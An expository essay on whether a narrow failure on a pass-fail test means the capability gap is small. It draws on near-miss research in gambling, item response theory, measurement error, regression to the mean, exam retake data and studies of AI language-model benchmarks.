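# Whether a near-miss on a pass-fail test shows that a capability gap is small

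## Near-misses, thresholds and the inference to a small gap

A pass-fail test reports only whether the person or system taking it met a set standard. Driving tests, many licensing exams and some of the tests that developers run on AI systems work this way. The standard is usually set by a threshold, the score or success rate needed to pass. A near-miss is a failure that looks close to a pass. People tend to conclude from a near-miss that the system lacks very little and will therefore probably pass soon. This is sometimes right, but it depends on several assumptions that a near-miss alone does not establish.

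A candidate answers 69 of 100 questions correctly on an exam with a threshold of 70. Each question is an item, the general term for a question or task in a test. The candidate's margin, the amount by which the result fell short of the threshold in the test's own units, is one point in this sitting. An employer cares more about the candidate's ability, the underlying trait that makes success more or less likely, which can only be inferred from results. The distance is how much that ability would have to change for the candidate to pass reliably. With a one-point margin, the distance may be almost zero if a well-prepared candidate misread a question or two, or considerable if a dozen of the 69 correct answers were lucky guesses.

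Much of the careful writing on near-misses comes from research on gambling, where the most used definition is R. L. Reid's from 1986. Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012) quote it in *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*, where a near-miss is a failure that "comes close to being successful". They also note that people who study industrial accidents use the term for the reverse case, a disaster that almost happened, which is a narrow pass. Reid's definition leaves open what counts as "close", which is the main difficulty.

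### Three kinds of near-miss

The exam candidate has a near-miss by score, which is a total just under the threshold. In a near-miss by partial progress, the system completes most of a single task, such as a proof with one gap in it or a computer program that passes every check but the last. In a near-miss by success rate, the share of repeated attempts at a task that pass is just below the required share, as when a system succeeds on 78% of attempts and the standard demands 80%.

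Partial progress and success rate can easily give different measures of how close someone or something is to passing. A program that fails the same final check a hundred times in a row has made nearly all the progress needed each time, but its success rate is zero. A darts player who either hits the bullseye or misses the board altogether might have a success rate just below the required one without ever narrowly missing the bullseye.

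In *The Epistemology of the Near Miss and Its Potential Contribution*, Bărboianu draws a partly similar division for games of chance. A combinatorial near-miss has every element of the winning combination except one, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine that pays for three cherries. A cumulative near-miss depends on a sum, as in blackjack. A physical near-miss occurs when the roulette ball lands in the slot next to the one the player bet on. Bărboianu points out that a cumulative win can always be rewritten as a combinatorial one, since "a total of 20 from two cards" is shorthand for a list of pairs of cards.

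The same rewriting works for the exam, and it shows how two failures that are both "one short" can differ. A pass is any answer sheet with at least 70 correct items. The candidate with 69 got 31 wrong, and correcting any one of them would have turned the fail into a pass. But the proof has only one gap, so somebody has to fill that gap or find a different proof.

A "fail" doesn't show how far short a candidate fell, since one who scored 69 gets the same result as one who scored 12. Anyone who calls a failure a near-miss is therefore relying on some further record, such as a mark sheet, the unfinished work or a log of earlier attempts, and the claim can be no more reliable than that record.

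Witts (2013), in *The Simultaneous Observing of Concurrently Available Schedules Procedure*, recounts that August Fey's original slot machine of 1895 had a window showing only the three symbols on the payline, the row that determines the prize. In 1907 Herbert Mills enlarged the window so that players could also see the symbols just above and below. A player could then see that the missing cherry had stopped one place too high. The larger window did not change anyone's chance of winning, but it showed players near-misses that they could not have seen on Fey's machine.

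### The inference in four premises

Set out in full, the step from a near-miss to a small gap that will soon close needs four premises.

1. The margin is not luck.
2. A small margin comes from a small distance in ability.
3. "Small" has a meaning on some scale.
4. A small distance takes little time or money to close.

A person who accepts the first three can say that the gap is small, but predicting an early pass requires the fourth as well. Someone who thinks each of the four is 80% likely, and independent of the others, should put the chance that all four hold at only about 41%.

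Luck affects the result because a system's scores vary across equivalent tests, which is known as measurement error. The candidate who scored 69 might have scored 73 or 64 on another day.

Even when luck played no part in the result, a narrow miss can hide a large capability gap. A climber might turn back fifty metres below a summit because daylight ran out, in which case an earlier start would be enough. But if those same fifty metres are a vertical ice wall and the climber has never used an ice axe, having climbed the rest of the mountain is poor evidence that they can climb the wall.

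Roulette clearly shows the need for a scale, because it has two obvious measures of nearness and they conflict. Players bet on a printed table, but the ball lands in a wheel where the numbers are in a different order. Sundali and colleagues consider the case in which 13 wins. Its neighbours are 10, 11, 14, 16 and 17 on the table, but 1 and 36 on the wheel. A chip on 11 is therefore close on the table but far away on the wheel, and the reverse is true of a chip on 1. When the researchers counted both kinds of neighbour, 40 of the 148 possible bets they considered were near-misses to 13. A broader definition of "near" makes near-misses more common and each one less remarkable. It is harder to determine whether ability has a scale that would resolve such conflicts.

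A small gap can be impossible to close. An adult who is one centimetre under the minimum height for a job will never pass, even though the measurement is accurate and centimetres are an excellent scale.

### Skill and chance

Reid's 1986 article also distinguishes games of skill, where a near-miss carries information about future success, from slot machines, where it carries none. Yong (2018), in *An Analysis of Behaviour on Near-miss Feedback in Slot-machine-like Contexts*, takes up Reid's account and uses target shooting to explain the distinction. A competitor can study where a shot landed, whether wide or very close, and adjust to bring the next one nearer. Witts gives the example of a basketball player trying a new way of taking free throws, for whom hitting the rim is a better sign than hitting only the backboard. He argues that a near-miss in a game of chance would be more accurately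 described as a full miss.

The arithmetic supports him. In an invented example, a machine has three independent reels, each with a 1 in 20 chance of stopping on a cherry, and pays out for three cherries. Before the spin, the chance of winning is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000. Once the first two reels have stopped on cherries, the chance rises to 1 in 20. If the third reel then stops on a lemon, the player loses, and the next spin starts again at 1 in 8,000. The player's mistake is to apply the 1 in 20 to that next spin. Bărboianu analyses the thought "I was that close" along these lines, separating the probabilities before the spin from those once part of the outcome is known. On average, such a machine also produces two cherries followed by something else nineteen times for every win.

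Modern machines weaken the connection further. A random number generator determines the result and the reels only display it, so the rise to 1 in 20 reflects only what the player has seen so far. Witts, drawing on work by Kevin Harrigan, describes reels with 22 visible positions and 256 virtual ones. Manufacturers can assign many virtual positions to the places just above and below the jackpot symbol and very few to the symbol itself. If the jackpot had 2 of the 256 and its two neighbours had 20 each, the reel would stop beside the jackpot twenty times as often as on it. A player who judged the odds by the near-misses would greatly overestimate the chance of winning.

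Reid's distinction is about feedback to the player. An outside observer who reads a shooter's score sheet a week later cannot correct the shooter's aim, but can still treat a close shot as evidence about later shots, because the ability that produced it will affect those too. Successes support predictions for the same reason. *The Predictive Utility of Past Success*, a study of how children aged four to seven forecast other people's performance, contrasts whistling a song with flicking a spinner onto a chosen colour. A person who has whistled the song once can probably do it again, whereas a successful flick reveals at most the spinner's odds.

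Whether a near-miss is a good sign therefore depends on whether it is linked to later success, and the label "game of chance" is only a rough guide to whether such a link exists. One gambling experiment created a link, apparently unintentionally. In 2003, Côté and colleagues gave people 48 trials on a video slot machine, with 9 wins and 12 near-misses, and arranged for a near-miss to come before every win. Players who took a near-miss on that machine as a good sign were right, because, as Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) point out in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, it meant a 75% chance of winning on the next trial, compared with an overall win rate of 19%.

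Scores on most tests of ability depend on both skill and chance. A multiple-choice exam, for example, rewards both knowledge and lucky guesses, and a total of 69 does not show how much each contributed.

People respond to apparent closeness even when it carries no information. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, had 40 volunteers play a simplified slot machine and rate their feelings after each outcome. When players had chosen their own symbol, they found near-misses more unpleasant than clear losses, but near-misses also increased their desire to keep playing. Most of that increase came from near-misses where the symbol passed through the payline and stopped one place beyond it. Symbols that stopped one place short did not have this effect, although the margin was the same.

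The evidence that near-misses make people keep gambling, rather than just want to, is much weaker than its reputation suggests. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near-misses keep gamblers playing, and the idea has been popular ever since. Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found the results inconsistent and inconclusive. They then ran their own. After training eight pigeons to peck for food on a three-light "slot machine", they replaced all wins with either near-misses or losses that looked less like wins. The birds averaged 613 pecks when near-misses made up 40% of outcomes and 784 when they made up 20%. In a second version, with different colours for the losing lights, the averages were 678 and 573 respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference among 178 students who played for small sums.

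These null results should be treated with some caution, because another experiment in the same paper cast doubt on the method. Pigeons that had clearly learned to associate a light with food did not peck for longer when the light appeared often than when it appeared rarely. If the procedure cannot detect the influence of a signal the birds had learned, it may not detect a near-miss effect either, though the same criticism applies to the earlier studies that reported one. Sundali and colleagues followed about 36 roulette players through 401 spins at a real casino and also found no sign that near-misses led them to play longer or place more bets.

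### Units for a distance

A claim that a failing system is close to passing is incomplete without a unit of distance. The usual unit is points, because the test already provides them, as with a score of 69 against a pass mark of 70. Distance can also be measured in odds of success. A system that passes 45% of its attempts has odds of 9 to 11, and needs even odds to reach a 50% threshold. For a single unfinished task, the measure might be the time a competent person would need to turn the failed attempt into a pass. Other possible measures are the money needed for tuition, extra attempts or computing, and the wait until the same candidate or a successor passes. These measures can differ for the same failure. A failed program could be one check short of passing, take an engineer an hour to repair, and come two years before the first system able to write it correctly without help.

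## What one passed or failed item says about ability

A score of 69, odds of 9 to 11 and an hour of repair work all describe a result. To infer ability from a result, we need an account of how ability produces passes and fails. The most developed account is item response theory. Psychologists and statisticians worked it out in the 1950s, and large admissions tests such as the GRE now use it. In this theory, the chance of a pass is determined by three numbers: the test-taker's ability, the item's difficulty and the item's discrimination.

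### The item response curve

In the common two-parameter version, the formula is

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

where *a* is the discrimination and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. As ability rises, the chance climbs along an S-shaped curve towards 100% without ever reaching it, and it sinks towards zero in the same way as ability falls. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, but with *a* = 1 each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e.

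Discrimination controls how steep the curve is. The chances of passing for a flat, a middling and a steep item are:

| Ability minus difficulty | Flat (*a* = 0.5) | Middling (*a* = 1) | Steep (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| +3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

A long-division sum might be a steep item, because almost everyone who knows the method gets it right and almost no one else does. An essay question marked by an erratic examiner would be flat. A system that fails the steep item probably has an ability below the item's difficulty. Failing the flat item is weak evidence of this, because a system one unit above the difficulty still fails 38% of the time.

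### Why distant items reveal so little

Fisher information measures how precisely a result lets us estimate ability. For this curve it is *a*²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. It is highest when p is one half, so an item is most informative about systems whose ability matches its difficulty. With *a* = 1, the information is 0.25 for such a system, 0.045 for one 3 units below the difficulty and about 0.0003 for one 8 units below.

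A very weak system will almost certainly fail a very hard item, so an observer who already knows that the system is far below the item's difficulty learns almost nothing from the failure. A pass would be very surprising, but it rarely happens.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate (roughly, its typical error) is about one divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of half a unit therefore requires total information of 4. With *a* = 1, that means 16 items if their difficulty matches the system's ability, 89 if they are all 3 units too hard, and about 12,000 if they are all 8 units too hard.

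A steep item gives more information than a flat one about systems whose ability is near the item's difficulty, but less about systems far from it. At its own difficulty, an item with *a* = 2 gives sixteen times as much information as one with *a* = 0.5. For a system 3 units below that difficulty, the flat item gives nearly four times as much as the steep one, whose curve has already levelled out near zero. The designers of a licensing exam mainly need to sort candidates near the threshold, so they have good reason to choose steep items with difficulties close to it, but this makes the exam a poor measure of how far below the threshold a clearly failing candidate is.

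A distance of 8 units would be very unusual among human candidates. Examinees seldom have abilities more than 3 units either side of zero, according to a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025). A language model's ability may change much more than this during training. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a training run in which ability rose from −7 to +7. The most informative items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, were very easy ones at the start of the run and very hard ones at the end.

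### Weighing a bare fail

Suppose a system has just failed an item with *a* = 1 and must be one of two kinds. A near system lies 0.5 below the item's difficulty and fails 62% of the time. A distant system lies 3 below and fails 95% of the time. Under Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, an observer multiplies the earlier odds that the system is distant by 95/62, or about 1.5. Someone who began by thinking the two kinds equally likely should now put the chance of a distant system at about 60%.

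The failure is weak evidence against a small gap. A pass would have been much stronger evidence for one, because the near system passes 38% of the time and the distant one only 5%, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

Suppose the observer can also see from the unfinished work that the system got most of the way through the task. How much this adds depends on how often each kind of system gets that far when it fails. If near systems do so in 60% of their fails and distant systems in 10%, the progress favours a near system by 6 to 1. The fail itself favours a distant system by 1.5 to 1, so the combined evidence favours a near system by about 4 to 1. If distant systems get that far in 50% of their fails, the progress favours a near system by only 1.2 to 1, and a distant system remains slightly more likely. The two pieces of evidence cancel out when the rate for distant systems is about 39%.

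Observers tend to have a sense of how often people who are close to succeeding produce a particular near-miss, but no idea how often people who are far from succeeding produce the same one. If an equation was on the formula sheet, a physics student who writes it down before going wrong has given only weak evidence of being close to a solution, because a student who was far from one could have copied it.

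*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 1,145 questions. Each question hides a practical impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility and decline to produce a plan. In some failed answers, the model noticed the problem but still produced a plan, which looks like partial progress.

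Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the questions, and MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, passing 8.8%. Dividing the published rates shows that "noticed but went ahead" made up about 30% of the fails for Opus and 26% for MiniMax, so knowing that a model noticed the trap before failing would barely help someone guess which of the two it was. GLM-5.1 had the highest share, about 60%, and ranked in the middle with a pass rate of 27%. Among failed answers on this test, noticing the trap was therefore a poor sign of a model's overall pass rate.

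### Two systems on one item

Two systems with abilities 0.1 below and 0.1 above the difficulty of an item with *a* = 1 pass it 47.5% and 52.5% of the time. If their results are independent, only the stronger system passes in 27.6% of trials (0.525 × 0.525), and only the weaker one passes in 22.6% (0.475 × 0.475). So in about half of all trials, one system passes and the other fails, even though their abilities differ by only 0.2. The weaker system is the one that passes in 45% of those split trials.

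Suppose instead that two systems have abilities 3 and 8 units below the item's difficulty. The gap between them is 25 times as large as in the previous example, and the stronger system has roughly 150 times the odds of passing. But both systems fail in 95% of trials, and in those trials the item shows no difference between them.

A riddle that spread online in early 2026 is a similar case. Someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 100 metres away, so should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports the odds that seven language models gave to "walk" over "drive". Six favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average odds against the right answer were between about 9 to 1 and about a million to 1, and the larger models were not consistently closer to getting it right. A tester who recorded only each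 model's preferred answer would miss these differences and see six identical fails.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in every phrasing, but its pass may overstate its ability. In all seven models, the preference for walking varied with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a sensible basis for the choice. GPT-OSS-120B's answers seem to reflect a different balance of the same considerations, and might not take into account that the car must come along.

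### Estimating ability from many items

Researchers can learn more from each result by fitting the curve to a large table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Hofmann and colleagues fitted difficulty and discrimination values to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They could then test a new model adaptively, as some exams test people. After each answer, the procedure re-estimates the model's ability and selects the item that gives the most information at that estimate. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, this gave steadier results than random selection while using a fiftieth as many items.

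The number of items needed varied with the model's stage of training. In one HellaSwag run, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

The method is weakest at the frontier, where people are most interested in near-misses. If none of the 102 models passed an item, the fit shows only that the item is very hard, and all such items get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new system that fails one of them could be close to passing or far from it. Hofmann and colleagues propose refitting the curve regularly as stronger models appear.

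In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) studied 20,986 items and 114 models. Before fitting their curves, they removed 1,685 items on which every text-generating model gave the same answer. Such items may be good questions, but they cannot help rank models that all give the same answer.

### When a capable system fails an easy item

The two-parameter curve attributes every fail to ability, difficulty and chance. But a capable system may also fail because the answer key is wrong, the wording is odd or the marking software cannot read its answer. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts an item as bad if, among other faults, it depends on format quirks or on knowledge outside the ability the test is meant to measure.

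A ceiling on the curve can allow for such failures by limiting even an extremely able system to passing an item at most, say, 90% of the time. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added this ceiling to a curve that already had a floor for lucky guesses. The ceiling improved the fit in only two of four sets of exam data, and the students' estimated abilities generally stayed the same. Linacre (2004), in *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes*, describes floors and ceilings as notoriously difficult to estimate and thinks that Lord gave up on the four-parameter model, which has both.

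A ceiling matters much more when reasoning from a single item, because there are no other answers to outweigh one careless slip. On a curve with *a* = 1 and no ceiling, a system 0.5 units below the item's difficulty is 93 times as likely to fail as one 5 units above it. With a ceiling of 90%, it is only about 6 times as likely. So if one attempt in ten goes wrong for reasons unrelated to ability, a fail is much weaker evidence of low ability than the basic curve implies.

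With four answer options, guessing sets a floor of 25% on the chance of passing. A pass then favours the near system over the distant one by less than 2 to 1, down from 8 to 1, while a fail still favours the distant system by 1.5 to 1.

Land and Bikel used the ceiling to detect wrong answer keys. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to give the official answer when it is correct, and less likely when it is wrong. The researchers fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 100% and once at zero, and flagged the items that the second curve fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, according to labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' opinions. In one flagged item, about business etiquette in Japan, the official answer was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

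The method separates many unreachable items from hard ones, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that a low ceiling can also mean that a valid item is beyond even the best current models.

Passing a mislabelled item can be a bad sign. One reward model, a system that grades other models' answers, agreed with the official answer on 78% of the items flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them too closely.

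Faulty items can badly distort a strong system's ranking. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. Their own method flags items on which success is associated with low scores on other items, or has no clear relation to those scores. Experts who reviewed the flagged items across nine benchmarks confirmed faults in up to 84% of them.

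### Prompts and wording

A model may fail a sound item because of how the tester presents it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Heejin Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question under six conditions, with 20 trials each. With no other instructions, the model passed 0 of 20. It passed 17 when Jo gave it an expert role and instructed it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. It passed 19 when the prompt also described the user's car and where it was parked, and all 20 when Jo added further background on the user's situation.

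On a curve with *a* = 1, a success rate of 85% puts a system 1.7 units above the item's difficulty. If the model's true rate without instructions was 15% or lower, it was at least 1.7 units below. The change of prompt would then have moved the same model by at least about 3.5 units, more than the gap between the near and distant systems in the earlier example. The framework does not work reliably, though. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 passed 100 of 100 trials with the framework alone, but only 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 when the same framework was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products.

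Whether such failures are irrelevant to ability is debatable. Wu and colleagues asked models about the facts they had just overlooked, without the distracting task, and in most cases the models knew them. They conclude that the models had the common sense but did not apply it. In Jo's study, when the model had failed without instructions, it corrected itself 95% of the time once the user asked how the car would get washed if they were walking. But that question nearly gives the answer away, as Jo concedes, and noticing such things unprompted is a large part of common sense. The 20 fails count in full for someone who plans to deploy the model with a bare prompt, but they are weak evidence of a large capability gap for someone asking what the model could do with modest help.

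Smaller changes of wording can matter too. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, add a term to the response curve for the effect of an item's phrasing. One phrasing is not enough to separate this effect from ability. A system that succeeds 60% of the time on one phrasing might average 70% over all natural phrasings if that one was unusually hard for it, or 50% if it was unusually easy. Jo and Wilson's solution is to average results over many rewordings of each question. In 38 of 56 experiments with small open models, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the rewordings, by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction.

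### Separating ability from other causes

A more ambitious approach models irrelevant influences alongside abilities. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) studied 68 agents from a competition to find rewards in a simulated arena. Because a single failure could have several causes, they used 69 tasks that varied the reward's size, distance and direction. From each agent's passes and fails, they estimated its navigation ability, its visual ability, any bias towards left or right, and a noise level for unexplained variation. An agent that misses rewards on its left but reliably reaches distant ones on its right can then receive a high navigation score and a high bias estimate, whereas a single-ability curve would give it a mediocre score.

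Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, extended the idea to language models. They had a language model rate 16,108 items on 18 scales of demand, covering various kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and estimated the level that each of 15 models could reach on every scale. In their illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels too low, however far the other three exceed the item's demands.

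Two of the 18 scales, along with a separate measure of how hard an item is to guess, cover features other than reasoning and knowledge that make items easier or harder. One scale rates how unusual an item is, since a model may pass a familiar one from memory. The other rates volume, since models fail an exercise that requires ten correct additions more often than one that requires a single addition, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

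A fair test of these profiles is whether they predict results on new items. The ADeLe Team reports figures for GPT-4o, one of the 15 models, all of which newer systems have since overtaken. The predictor gave an item that GPT-4o passed a higher chance of success than one it failed 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both items came from kinds of task absent from the predictor's training data.

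## Chance near the threshold

A total over many items is steadier than the result on any one of them, because lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel out. A test-taker's true score is the average they would get over many equivalent tests, and the standard error of measurement is how far a score from one sitting typically falls from that average. ETS's *Understanding Your Scores*, a guide to the Praxis licensing tests for American teachers, gives the rule of thumb that if the standard error is 3 points, about two-thirds of test-takers will score within 3 points of their true score.

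If every item is treated as an independent draw with the same chance of success, the candidate with 69 correct answers out of 100 has a rough standard error of √(100 × 0.69 × 0.31), or about 4.6 points. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 59% to 77%, and the threshold of 70 is well inside that range. An exam with 400 items would halve the range, but narrowing it to one percentage point either side would take more than 8,000 items.

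Besides guessing, the choice of questions also causes scores to vary. McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, describe two doctors who each know half of what they should. One knows about condition P and the other about condition Q, so who passes depends on which condition the examiners happen to ask about. Similarly, a computer program that always gives the same answer to the same question would get 69 on this exam every time, but could do better or worse on another exam of the same kind.

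### A point either side of the line

If a candidate's true success rate is either 65% or 75%, a score of 69 favours the lower rate by about 1.7 to 1. A score of 70, which is a pass, still favours the lower rate, by 1.1 to 1, and a score of 71 favours the higher one by 1.5 to 1. A score of 60 would favour the lower rate by about 130 to 1. An employer who hires the candidate with 70 and rejects the one with 69 therefore treats two people very differently on nearly identical evidence. If the employer knows nothing else about them, there is about a 56% chance that the one who passed has the higher true success rate.

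Chance changes the result mainly for people close to the pass mark, as *Making students' marks fair* notes about pass-fail medical exams. A candidate with a true rate of 69% would pass about 46% of the time, while one with a true rate of 50% would pass about once in 25,000 sittings.

Some examiners lower the pass mark to allow for chance. *Determining whether Community Health Workers are 'Deployment Ready' Using Standard Setting* describes a panel that lowered its pass mark by one standard error, partly because trainees who narrowly failed might be safe to work with extra supervision. On the 100-item exam, lowering the threshold from 70 to 65 would cut the failure rate of candidates with a true rate of 70% from 45% to 12%. It would also raise the pass rate of candidates with a true rate of 60% from 2.5% to 18%, and candidates who scored 64 would become the new near-misses.

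*Accuracy of a Testing Result* (2026), which the US National Board for Respiratory Care wrote for its exam candidates, uses the standard error to advise people who have failed. One of the board's exams has a pass mark of 102 correct answers and a standard error of 5, which gives a 99% margin of 13 points. A candidate whose true score was exactly 102 would therefore score below 89 only about once in 200 sittings. A true score of 102 is possible for someone who scores 89, but the result does not make it likely.

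### Regression to the mean

How likely a near-miss is to result from a good day depends on who else takes the exam. Suppose that true scores on the 100-item exam average 60, with a standard deviation of 8, and that measurement error is 4.6. A score of 69 could come from someone with a true score of 65 who had a good day or someone with a true score of 73 who had a bad one. In this group, people with a true score of 65 are about three times as common, so the good day is the more likely of the two explanations.

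The best estimate lies between the score and the group's average. How close it is to the score depends on the exam's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Here the reliability is 8² / (8² + 4.6²), or about 0.75. The candidate scored 9 points above the average, so the estimate is 60 + 0.75 × 9, or about 67. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, candidates who scored 69 would average about 67 on an equivalent exam, even if none of them had forgotten anything.

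The same score leads to a different answer in a stronger group. In the table, only the group's average changes, while the spread and the measurement error stay fixed.

| Average true score in the group | Estimated true score after scoring 69 | Chance of passing an equivalent exam with no further learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.3 | 20% |
| 60 | 66.8 | 33% |
| 70 | 69.2 | 48% |
| 80 | 71.7 | 64% |

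In the strongest group, the best guess is that the candidate who failed is above the threshold and was unlucky. NBRC tells candidates that even if they missed by only a point or two, they are unlikely to pass a retake without further study. It gives no figures for this. On these assumptions, the advice would be sound for a weak group but wrong for a strong one.

The estimate of a candidate's true score also depends on how much true scores vary within the group. If they averaged 60 with a standard deviation of only 4, reliability would fall to 0.43 and the estimate for a score of 69 would be about 64. For this reason, Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, object to judging exams by their reliability. An exam that admits only people who have passed an earlier one will have candidates with a narrow range of ability,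 so its reliability will be low even if its questions are good.

Choosing the group takes judgement. A medical student belongs to a year group, a university and a country, which may have different averages. The choice is harder for a new AI model, which could plausibly be compared with its developer's earlier models, other models of its size or everything else released that year. Someone who expects the new model to be far better than any of them may reasonably give their average little weight, but then needs another reason to think that 69 was not a lucky score.

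### The best of many attempts

Regression to the mean is much stronger when someone picks a score because it was high. A system with a true score of 60 that takes twenty equivalent 100-item tests will score about 69 on the best of them, on average. It also has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. If its developer reports only the best run, readers will see a system that missed by a point, when its true score is 10 points below the pass mark.

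The same thing can happen without anyone intending to mislead, if twenty developers each test one system of this ability and only the highest score makes the news. Anyone who knows how many attempts there were can allow for this. A simpler remedy is to test the winning system again and ignore its first score, since the new score will be 60 on average.

Candidates who retake an exam until they pass create a similar selection effect. Someone with a true score of 67 passes about 30% of sittings, so they have a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if they learn nothing in between.

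### What happens when people retake exams

Retake records should show how many narrow failures were bad luck, but most published figures group all repeaters together. The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026) reports that 76% of first-time candidates and 34% of repeaters passed US bar exams in 2025. *How Do Candidates Perform When Repeating the American Board of Physical Medicine* (Robinson, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2016) covers doctors who sat a specialist exam in rehabilitation medicine between 2010 and 2014. On the first part of the exam, 90% passed at the first attempt, 58% at the second, 41% at the third and 17% at the fourth or later, though the last figure could plausibly be anything from 3% to 31%. Candidates whose first score was closer to the pass mark were more likely to pass later.

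The strongest candidates pass and leave the group at each round, so these falling rates do not mean that people get worse with practice. Others give up, and ETS's *Personalizing Pathways to Licensure* reports that would-be teachers are more likely to do so the further they are from passing. Those closest to the threshold also tend to retake sooner.

By a rough calculation, luck could account for about two-thirds of the 58%. If scores on two equivalent sittings had a correlation of 0.85 and nobody learned anything in between, about 38% of people who failed an exam with a 90% pass rate would pass it the second time. The other 20 percentage points would have to come from learning or from the weakest candidates not retaking the exam, and the published pass rates don't show how much each contributed.

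McManus and Ludka had better data, covering 70,856 attempts by 39,335 candidates at the first part of the membership exam for UK physicians, which has allowed unlimited attempts since 1999. The average mark at the first attempt was about 4 percentage points below the pass mark, so candidates who failed by less than that were above average, and regression to the mean alone should have lowered their marks slightly at the second attempt. In one of the fitted models, starting ability has a standard deviation of 11 points and measurement error is about 4.5, so regression to the mean alone would move a candidate from 1 point below the pass mark to about 1.5 below. However, these candidates did not get worse on average.

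A typical candidate's mark was about 4 points higher at the second attempt than at the first, and 9 points higher by the fourth. The weakest candidates gained the most. Average marks kept rising until the tenth attempt, which luck cannot easily explain, since good and bad luck should balance out across thousands of people. These gains may not apply equally to everyone who narrowly failed, because some never retook the test and those who did may have been the ones who had studied. The fitted curves also level off, for some candidates below the pass mark.

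Even so, some people pass partly by luck, and McManus and Ludka argue that luck contributes more with every attempt, starting with the second. They see no reason for a fixed limit of, say, six attempts, since the role of chance doesn't change suddenly at the seventh, and suggest raising the pass mark each time instead. Their extreme case is Cha Sa-soon, who passed the theory part of South Korea's driving test on her 950th attempt. She is very unlikely to have passed by guessing alone, because with four options per question, guessing would have had well under a 1% chance of producing a pass even in 950 tries, and her scores had reportedly been rising slowly.

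Higher marks on a retake might also come from having seen the questions before, but the evidence conflicts. Feinberg, Raymond and Haist (2015), in *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams*, found that people who happened to get an identical exam the second time gained no more than those who got a different version. Zhou and Cao (2020), in *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?*, found that people who got the identical exam tended to gain more on a licensing test.

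Feinberg and colleagues also found that when candidates saw a question again after getting it wrong the first time, they chose the same wrong answer 68% of the time. Guessing afresh among four or five options would produce the same answer only 20 to 25% of the time, so many of the original errors were probably consistent mistakes rather than guesses. For a candidate who makes such mistakes, luck comes mostly from which questions are on the exam, and repeating the same exam would make the score look more certain than it is.

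### Scientists either side of a funding line

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for a type of grant worth $1.3 million on average. Reviewers scored each proposal, and funding depended largely on whether the score reached a set line. The study compared 623 applicants just below the line with 561 just above it.

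Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including their earlier publications, their citations and the standing of their institutions, as one would expect if chance largely decided which side of the line a proposal fell on. Applicants could not set their own scores precisely. A jump in the number of proposals at the line would suggest manipulation, but Wang and colleagues found no significant jump.

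The next year, the near-miss group had 11.2% fewer scientists still active in the NIH system than the narrow winners. Those who remained published about as many papers as the winners over ten years, but more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

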